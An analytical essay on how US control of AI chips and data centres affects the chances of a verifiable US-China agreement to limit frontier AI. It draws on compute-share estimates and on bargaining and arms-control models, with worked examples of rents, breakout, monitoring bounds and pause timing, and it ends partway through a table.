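# Control of compute and states' willingness to accept verifiable limits on AI

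## The question, and who controls compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation involved. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. China, whose models are the closest rivals to the American ones, has far less. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese buyers. Over the same period, researchers have drafted agreements under which states would limit their AI development and check each other's compliance.

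Control of compute could make an agreement on verifiable AI limits more or less likely. A state that is ahead because it controls an input has more to lose from a limit than the states behind it. It also has more time before anyone catches up, and more to trade. The states that lack the input may want a limit more, because they are losing the race, or trust it less, because they could do little if the stronger side cheated.

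A strategic input is something scarce that a weapon or a powerful technology needs and that few states can supply. Uranium was one in 1945, and advanced AI chips are one today. In economics, a rent is income or advantage above cost that an owner gets because others cannot supply the same thing. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing, describes a case from 2026 in which leading chips may go to China only if the US Treasury takes a 25% cut. A government can collect such a cut only while the buyer has no equally good chip at home. A rent can also be a non-monetary advantage, such as a few months' lead in military or scientific uses of AI.

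Verifiable restraint means that parties agree to limit how they develop or use a technology and can check each other's compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. Finke points out that such a cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

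### Why compute is a strategic input

Data and algorithms, the other inputs to AI, can be copied in full, but compute is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for using compute to verify an agreement because of this and four other properties. Frontier developers need compute, and the amount they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and inspectors can measure them in operations per second or in memory. Few companies have the computing capacity or the tools to make it. Because chips are physical, one state can check another's, but it can also keep chips from the other, and the board notes that this makes compute contested.

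American companies, above all Nvidia, dominate the design of AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Factories then print the designs onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern using light. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, according to *Global AI Analysis*, a set of online charts. Japanese firms supply much of the blank silicon and most of the light-sensitive chemicals, if the figures in the anonymous *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* are right. Most of the printing happens in Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

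The printed processor then goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are the leading makers of this memory. *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks three critical parts of the process: advanced wafers, packaging and memory. TSMC supplies the wafers and packaging. The finished chips go into data centres. According to Stanford HAI, the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

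So the United States controls only part of the chain. It has the design firms and the data centres, but depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands for much of what lies between. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the American controls, argues that the October 2022 rules brought in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and that both governments still resist parts of them. An American offer of chips, or a threat to withhold them, works only as long as those other governments cooperate. China also has scarce inputs of its own, and by May 2025 it had responded to the controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths.

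China lacks a domestic supply chain of similar quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because the chips differ in processing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) that would have the same processing power on paper. Measured this way, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million. Huawei's output is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei. The American side also has other suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

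Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei for now. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, the lower performance of each chip matters more, because SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, cannot buy advanced lithography machines and probably cannot produce anything finer than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei does better at connecting chips, wiring 384 into a single fast system where Nvidia's standard rack has 72, and the two companies may be level on memory bandwidth per dollar. These strengths narrow the gap in what Chinese laboratories can do with their chips but do little to increase the supply.

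### Who has how much

The latest estimate by country, dated 27 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and domestic production data. It finds that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving roughly 18% for everyone else. The American share seems to be rising. According to yearly figures from the same research, relayed in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, the United States received between 60% and 63% of new capacity in 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number over the whole period, but they were weaker.

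Older figures differ, mostly because they measure something else. Epoch AI gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, based on where large clusters were located in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's current share of owned chips, measured in gigawatts of power, at around 11%. For 2031 it assumes 15% for China, 5% for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world outside the United States, so the United States would still have over two-thirds even with China's share growing.

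The company that uses a chip may not own it or be based in the country where it is located. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's work on smuggling notes that American rules generally permit Chinese companies to rent capacity abroad, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. A count of chips in China would leave out these chips. They help ByteDance train models, but for control of compute they are a poor substitute for chips at home, because another government could cut off access to them.

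Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 undeclared H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of the total, one based on supply and the other on what Chinese models need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese firms use remotely, but the newsletter considers the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude. That total would be about a sixth of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, though the two counts use different methods and may not refer to the same date.

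The uncertainty between a tenth and a sixth would matter to an inspector, who would need to know where the chips are, but it doesn't change who is ahead.

### The gap between the models

The US lead in models is much narrower than its lead in chips. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. US government tests show similar gaps. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the Chinese model, released that June, with an American model from the previous December overall and with one from February in cyber skills, which are lags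 of about six and four months.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the cyber gap for recent models whose weights anyone can download was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind in October, a record low. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag may reach nine months.

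The 3% is a difference in scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, and scores bunch together when a test is easy for everybody. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and the American model Mythos Preview got 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they got 41.7% and 80.1%. Four to nine months is a fair summary of the 2026 estimates, but most of them measure the time between public release dates, so they miss models that a company has finished but not released.

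Finke assumes a gap of about seven months and adds that the incentives of parties to an agreement may depend sensitively on the size of this gap. If so, the twofold difference between the estimates is a problem.

### Chips and access to models

A sevenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of only some months, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that American security agencies said on 8 September 2026 that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from US models this way. China's embassy has called such accusations against one company, Moonshot, entirely unfounded. A state might also control access to the strongest models, which works differently from controlling compute. A company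 that serves a model over the internet can close an account immediately, but it can't easily undo what the customer has already learned.

Estimates of how much distillation helps depend on modelling. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation would cut this lead roughly in half. The estimate is second-hand and should carry little weight alone. Some evidence suggests that distillation copies certain abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability in July 2026, but when British and American testers asked it to build working software exploits, it scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models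 by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

Controls on chips can be evaded too. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) lists smuggling networks alongside distillation among the ways that Chinese companies have drawn on American technology. But smugglers have to move each chip, and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Stopping chip sales also takes effect more slowly than cutting off access to models. The buyer keeps the chips already delivered, and its loss grows as they age, because new computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Losing access to models does harm on the first day, but the harm fades as rivals catch up. Since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI's index, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already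 downloaded.

### Three possible effects

Control of compute could act on a state's willingness to accept limits in three ways, and all of them may operate at once.

Controlling most of the world's compute may raise a state's no-agreement payoff, which is what it expects to get if there is no deal and the race goes on. A limit would make the leader give up the rents it now collects and the larger ones it hopes for. The follower expects less from the race, which ought to make a limit more attractive to it. But a lot depends on what the limit would freeze. A cap that held both sides at their current levels would keep the follower in second place, and a government that expects to make its own chips in a few years might prefer to keep racing.

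Control of compute may also give the leader time to stop safely. Any pause carries the risk of breakout, in which a state that has promised to stop secretly advances. A leader some months ahead has a longer response window, the time in which it can answer a breakout before the advance becomes decisive. Anthropic, which develops frontier models and competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. The company has an obvious interest in the first claim, and the second needs testing. A follower that stops while the leader secretly continues has no lead to protect it and may find out too late, so it has reason to demand stronger checks before it signs. It might also welcome a pause by the leader as a chance to close the gap.

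Finally, control gives the leader something to offer or withhold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The council presents this as a reason to keep the controls, but the same figure shows how much a leader could offer in exchange for inspections or a cap. Withholding chips is the harsher approach. The Cairo Review quotes a supporter of export controls who hopes to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", but the essay argues that such pressure blocks a safety agreement and raises the risk of a conflict over Taiwan.

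An offer of chips benefits the follower but also makes it more dependent on the leader. Epoch estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. If a government in that position accepted a limit in return for chips, the leader could use the next shipment to ask for further concessions. So the follower may well take the chips and keep funding its own factories.

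## Bargaining theory: when an advantage changes the terms and when it prevents a deal

A state that controls most of the world's chips can demand better terms than its rivals, but this advantage alone does not prevent a deal. Bargaining theory treats a conflict as a negotiation in which each state works out what it would get without a deal. Its central result is that when fighting would destroy lives and resources, some deal would leave both states better off.

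Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states bargaining over $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose that state A would win with probability p and that war would cost the states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than p + c_B. The range between these limits is c_A + c_B wide, whatever p is. If A's chance of winning in the $100 example rose to 80%, A would want at least $60 and B would accept anything above zero. The range would still be $40 wide, but both ends would have moved in A's favour.

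*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) applies the same reasoning to arms races. States spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of world production, although they could in principle have negotiated the same balance of power for less.

### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical and come from none of these works. A leader and a follower compete for an AI prize worth 100. Racing costs each 10 and carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that destroys the prize for both. If they accept a limit, they avoid those costs and the risk falls to 5%, which leaves a prize with an expected value of 95 to divide.

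| | Leader has a 70% chance of winning | Leader has an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the race to the leader | 46 | 54 |
| Value of the race to the follower | 14 | 6 |
| Value of restraint to both together | 95 | 95 |
| Joint surplus from a deal | 35 | 35 |
| Equal share under restraint | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Leader's shares that suit both | 46 to 81 | 54 to 89 |

If the leader has a 70% chance of coming first and there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe, racing is worth 56 to it, or 46 after the cost of racing. An equal share of the restrained world is worth slightly more, so the leader can accept equal terms. If its chance of coming first rises to 80%, racing is worth 54 after the cost, and the leader refuses equal terms. It starts to refuse them when its chance of coming first passes about 72%. The surplus is 35 in both cases, because the two sides together save 20 on racing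 and gain 15 from a lower risk of catastrophe, regardless of who is ahead.

So an advantage can prevent a treaty with equal terms but leave other treaties possible. At 80% the leader could take 60 and leave the follower 35, and both would do much better than in the race. In an AI agreement, unequal terms might mean a higher cap for the leader, or a concession by the follower on some other issue. The follower's government may or may not be able to win domestic support for such terms.

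The surplus also depends on how dangerous the two governments think the race is. If both believed that racing carried the same 5% risk as restraint, the surplus would fall from 35 to 20. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gives low perceived danger as the most obvious reason why the great powers now show little interest in nuclear arms control. In the Cold War, it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the danger vivid. Weisiger adds that a government that seems eager for a limit invites its rival to demand concessions in return, for instance over Ukraine. A state leading in AI would run the same risk if it talked openly about catastrophe, even if its chips gave it a stronger bargaining position.

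### Rents that a limit destroys or preserves

So far, a limit has taken nothing from the leader except its chance of winning. But it might also end a rent, such as the profit from selling the strongest models to the rest of the world. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning and earns 20 from such sales while the race continues. The race is now worth 74 to the leader and still 6 to the follower. The surplus falls to 15, and the leader will accept a limit only if it gets at least 74 of the 95 that restraint provides. If the rent is 40, the leader needs at least 94 and the follower 6. Together they need 100, which is 5 more than restraint can provide. No deal is possible once the rent exceeds 35.

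This assumes that the leader keeps the rent even if a catastrophe follows. If a catastrophe would also destroy the rent, the leader's expected rent is only 80% of the full amount, and a rent of 40 would leave a surplus of 3.

The effect of the rent also depends on who pays it. If the follower pays it, for example through a markup on chips, then ending it transfers 40 from the leader to the follower. The surplus stays at 35, and the follower can compensate the leader. The 25% cut that the US Treasury takes on some chip sales to China is partly a rent of this kind, if Chinese buyers bear some of the cost. But if a limit ends the leader's profits from customers in third countries, the follower does not gain what the leader loses.

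Some limits preserve rents. Suppose that the leader earns 20 from being ahead and expects to lose it as others catch up. A freeze would protect that income and, if outsiders were paying it, raise the surplus from 35 to 55. A military lead is harder to count as a joint gain because most of the leader's benefit comes at the follower's expense, and the follower would want something in return for agreeing to freeze it. The same limit could also preserve one benefit of being ahead and reduce another. A cap on training, for example, might protect a government's military lead but cut the sales of its chip companies, whose customers keep buying more chips to train larger models.

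### Disagreement, indivisible prizes and shifts in power

Fearon's result holds only if the two states have compatible views of who would win. If each were certain of victory in the $100 example, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational states end up in this position because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work.

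Finished but unreleased models give AI companies private information of this kind. In the worked example, though, the two sides must disagree widely before a deal becomes impossible. A leader that puts its chance of winning at 80% wants 54. That rules out a deal only once the follower puts its own chance at about 65%, which would make the race worth 42 to it.

A deal may also fail because the parties cannot divide the prize. If the first state to build some decisive AI system takes everything, there may be no way to give the other state a third of it. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal exists even for an indivisible prize, because the parties could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting. In the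 worked example, a lottery with odds of 80 to 20 for the restrained prize would be worth 76 to the leader and 19 to the follower, against 54 and 6 in the race. But the loser would have to let the winner take everything. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a form of the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power or the motive to break it.

The commitment problem is the more serious threat to a deal between unequal states. Suppose that one state is getting stronger. It would like to promise its rival a generous share in the future, but once it is strong it can demand more, and the rival knows this. The most that it can credibly offer is everything available today plus whatever it will still be willing to give up later. If the rival can get more than that by fighting now, it fights. Powell writes M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and the declining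 state can each secure by force, B for the total value of the benefits they are dividing, and δ for the weight they put on the next period. Bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

In Powell's formula, a shift in power prevents a deal when the rising state's gain in power over one period exceeds the surplus from agreement. A slow shift does not prevent a deal, because the two states can keep adjusting the terms. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize and both states are patient, the formula implies that the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by more than 25 percentage points in a single period to prevent a deal.

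Jumps of that size seem to have been unusual. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in power from economic growth exceedingly rare. Some AI developers expect faster change once models do much of the research on their successors. If they are right, the historical record would be a poor guide. A leader that expected its advantage in chips to fade over ten years could renegotiate as it faded, but one that expected the follower to overtake it suddenly, through a breakthrough that needed few chips, would have reason to use its advantage while it lasted.

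Concessions can also cause such jumps. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because, as Fearon notes, the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Chips that a leader offers in return for a limit would also make the follower stronger. Powell's analysis suggests delivering them in small instalments, because a concession leads to war only if it shifts power in a large step. The leader could then make each shipment conditional on compliance since the last one, but the follower would remain dependent on the leader.

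Control of a physical input can also make promises more reliable. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, so that its rival has no reason to attack first. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Similarly, a state could move chips abroad or shut them down, although it could not give up what its engineers had learned.

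In the same article, Powell argues that a state that must pay forever to deter a rival may decide that eliminating the threat would be cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. By this logic, an agreement that left the leading state paying for both the race and inspections would offer it little. Powell also shows that a faction in government may choose a fight that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power and its domestic rivals cannot promise it an equal share later. Rents from compute could create a similar split, because companies that lose sales under a limit would not automatically receive any of the country's gain from a lower risk of catastrophe.

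### Hidden arming

A deal on AI also has to account for secret advances. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose whether to make. If the choice is fully visible, peace holds, because the state knows its rival would attack before the investment paid off and so doesn't invest. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

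So a leader might act against a follower that had done nothing in secret. Coe and Vaynman explain why the suspected state doesn't just allow inspections. It faces a transparency-security trade-off, the risk that an inspection that proves compliance also reveals secrets that would help the inspecting side in a conflict.

### The model of Coe and Vaynman

In the model, state B can arm and state A can monitor it. In each period A either offers B a settlement or starts a conflict, which may be an invasion, a set of sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to be open or closed to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then chooses whether to invest in new arms, which takes resources and succeeds with a certain probability. At the start of the next period, A may learn that B has invested. This is more likely if B is open, for example because it has admitted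 inspectors, than if B is closed and A has to rely on spies and satellites. A can miss an investment but never gets a false alarm.

Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. Hiding its arming is not the reason, since A expects B to arm anyway.

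In a closed deal, A offers B better terms in return for not arming and watches from outside. B complies if the risk of losing those terms outweighs the temptation to cheat. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, this requires

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the surplus from the deal, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is how much better off B is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The bracket on the left is the chance that A learns of the cheating, either by detecting the attempt before it succeeds or because success reveals it.

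This condition sets a minimum level of transparency. In the hypothetical example, suppose the follower is the state that might arm. The surplus is 35, and an attempt costs 1 and brings a gain of 60 if it succeeds. If the chance of success is 10% per period, the leader needs only a 5% chance of detecting the attempt in each period. If the follower works twice as fast, so that its chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 14%. If the gain is also 80 instead of 60, it rises to 29%. With the original speed and gain, a rent of 20 reduces the surplus to 15, which leaves the leader less to offer for compliance and raises the required chance of detection from 5% to 26%.

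If outside monitoring falls short of the floor, the two states need an open deal. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also learn where B's forces are weak or how to attack them. This creates a ceiling on transparency, above which A would do better to use the information in a war or an arms race than to keep its side of the bargain. B refuses inspections that would exceed this ceiling, so an open deal is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

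In the worked example the ceiling is fairly high. Expelling the inspectors and then arming would be worth about 11 to the follower (a 10% chance of 66 and a 90% chance of 6, minus the cost of 1), which leaves 84 of the 95 for the leader. The deal holds unless inspections raise the value of the race to the leader from 54 to more than 84. With a rent of 20, the race would already be worth 74 to the leader, and this margin would shrink from 30 to 10. Rents therefore raise the floor and also make the ceiling easier to reach.

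Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. This holds even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would see the cheating at once and respond just as quickly as it would have without a deal. The agreement leaves A no worse off militarily and saves both sides money in the meantime.

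For AI, this result gives reason to doubt that a leader needs a long response window before it can agree to stop. But a leader that had paused might respond more slowly than one that had never stopped, because it had lost engineers or let its data centres go to other uses. Signing would then leave it worse off, and some lead would be useful as insurance.

Two of Coe and Vaynman's cases show how much the severity of the trade-off can vary. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for hiding those weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the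 regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. That assumes Washington wanted disarmament more than it wanted a new government in Baghdad, which is doubtful.

The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, by contrast, succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. In the second round, the negotiators limited inspections of missile production to one plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The treaty followed in 1987. Better procedures probably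 helped, but the Soviet leadership had also changed in 1985, and the new leaders suspected that the military opposed inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. It is unclear from this case how much each change contributed.

The Iraqi, interwar and Cold War arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore relevant to some of the largest arms races in history, though it did not necessarily cause all that spending. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what policymakers said at the time, but a government that opposes a treaty for other reasons has an incentive to complain about spying.

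### What an advantage in compute changes

A state with more chips can complete a secret training run sooner, which means a higher λ. The minimum level of transparency is therefore higher for the leader than for the follower, all else equal. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both be monitored. The same surplus must then outweigh both states' temptations, so a leader that could break out quickly uses up much of it even if the follower poses little danger. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, there is no deal. An advantage that makes the leader feel safe enough to sign can therefore make the follower less willing to do so.

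Either the leader or the follower could gain more from cheating. One secret advance might let a follower overtake the leader. It might also turn a leader's lead of some months into permanent dominance, or add little to the advantage the leader already has. The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the level of the limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. Similarly, a cap that left both states with substantial AI capacity should be easier to monitor than a complete halt.

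Control of supply also helps the leader monitor its rival without inspectors. A government that licenses chip exports knows roughly how many chips its rival has bought, so it is more likely to detect a violation, though smuggling makes this knowledge less reliable. The follower has no sales records from which to infer what the leader is doing, so it probably needs inspections more.

What inspectors might learn depends on which secrets are kept near the chips. The trade-off is milder at civilian sites in a country with a free press than at military sites in a closed one. Both sides would have something to hide from data-centre inspectors. The leader might reveal methods that help the follower catch up. The follower might reveal where it gets its chips, which the leader could use to cut off the supply. The follower, being weaker, would also have more to fear if the leader used what it learned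 in a conflict.

### What the model leaves out

Coe and Vaynman allow for some ways around the trade-off. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, although each side might fear that the inspectors were biased or infiltrated. Better sensors could replace inspectors, as satellites did in some Cold War agreements. Either method helps only if the state that lacks the input can also rely on it. A follower may have weaker satellites and less influence over the third party than the leader.

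Other omissions matter more for AI. The model has only two states, but other governments in the chip supply chain could withdraw a reward or punishment that a deal relied on. A state in the model either arms or doesn't, whereas AI developers can train slightly above a cap. Each state is uncertain only about whether the other has secretly invested, so the two cannot disagree about how valuable or dangerous the technology is. Coe and Vaynman also leave out the risk of accidents, which is central to models built for AI races. Including it would enlarge the surplus and make a deal easier if both governments believed in the risk.

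The model's most important omission is the civilian value lost under the limit itself. It assumes that a state that doesn't arm gives up nothing of civilian value, so a deal always produces a surplus. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge the problem in a footnote about the years between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and the ban would have been easy to monitor, but they would have lost cars, trucks and tractors. A broad cap on compute resembles that ban. It would be easier to check than a rule about what developers may do with their chips, but it would destroy more commercial value. In the worked example, a loss of more than 35 leaves nothing to agree on even with perfect monitoring. A cap on only the largest training runs would destroy less value, but inspectors would have to distinguish those runs from the chips' other uses.

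## Models of AI competition with unequal compute

Coe and Vaynman take the speed of a secret advance as given. In AI, that speed depends on how much compute the cheating state has and how much it can learn from its rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes both factors in a model of a pause agreed by a leader and a follower.

The starting point is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. In it, the United States and China sign a deal in 2029 that rules out racing to superintelligence, and they pause work on stronger models from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, both governments report how much compute they have, and inspectors check their chips and data centres. The plan works only if each country would have time to act on evidence that the other was cheating.

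### How fast a follower catches up

Part of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which moves at speed a. The rest comes from diffusion, Gan's term for knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the number of months the follower needs to catch up is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

When the leader stops, the ratio δG₀/a is the rate at which the follower is learning from the leader divided by the follower's own rate of discovery.

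Suppose that a follower is six months behind the leader and keeping pace, and that 80% of its progress comes from learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to learn as the gap narrowed. Near the end it would have only its own research, which runs at a fifth of the original speed. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

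The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses them to calculate the share of progress that must come from diffusion, which is 81% in the full model. That share is sensitive to the size of the lead. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Estimates of the real gap between American and Chinese models also range from about four to eight months.

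A leader with a 12-month lead could also pause alone. In Gan's scenario, a race carries an 80% chance of global catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27%, so the follower's participation adds little to a short pause. It matters for longer pauses, because the leader cannot stop alone for more than a year without being overtaken. A joint two-year pause reduces the risk to 7%. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. If it doesn't, the risk with a two-year pause is 79%.

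### Two bounds on monitoring

Gan assigns a payoff to each outcome to find out when both countries would sign and comply. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1.0. If one country advances while its rival waits, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and control of the technology 4, that the two countries would share control equally, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

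The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both pay for it, and each then decides whether to comply or advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a breakout within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Write m for the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret programme, in findings per month, and w for the length of the window. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and compliance pays at least as well as cheating if

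m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

T is the payoff from a successful breakout, R from a race and C from a joint pause. In the example, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

The other bound comes from the cost. No country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so

m ≤ (C − R)/η

where η is the cost per unit of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27. That gives a maximum of 0.056 findings per month. The two bounds are compatible only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. Coe and Vaynman also have an upper limit on monitoring, but theirs comes from the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan counts only the resources spent and leaves out the security cost of inspection, so the true maximum could be lower.

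Weak monitoring is enough to deter cheating in this model. At the start of the pause, when the window for catching a breakout is 12 months, deterrence requires only 0.032 findings per month. That rate gives a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, so a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require 0.19 findings per month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

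Deterrence also requires that the victim of a breakout would restart in response. If a race is dangerous enough, the victim may prefer to wait and accept second place. If the risk is 80%, as in Gan's scenario, rather than 40%, the leader would not restart during the first six months, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After that, safety research reduces the danger enough to make the threat of restarting credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the agreement brings too little benefit to justify what the countries give up for it. When a full-speed race carries a risk of 28%, they can sustain the agreement for only the first few days.

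### Why the response window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI systems but continue to build data centres. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only every year because it takes four times the compute to double it. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

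| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

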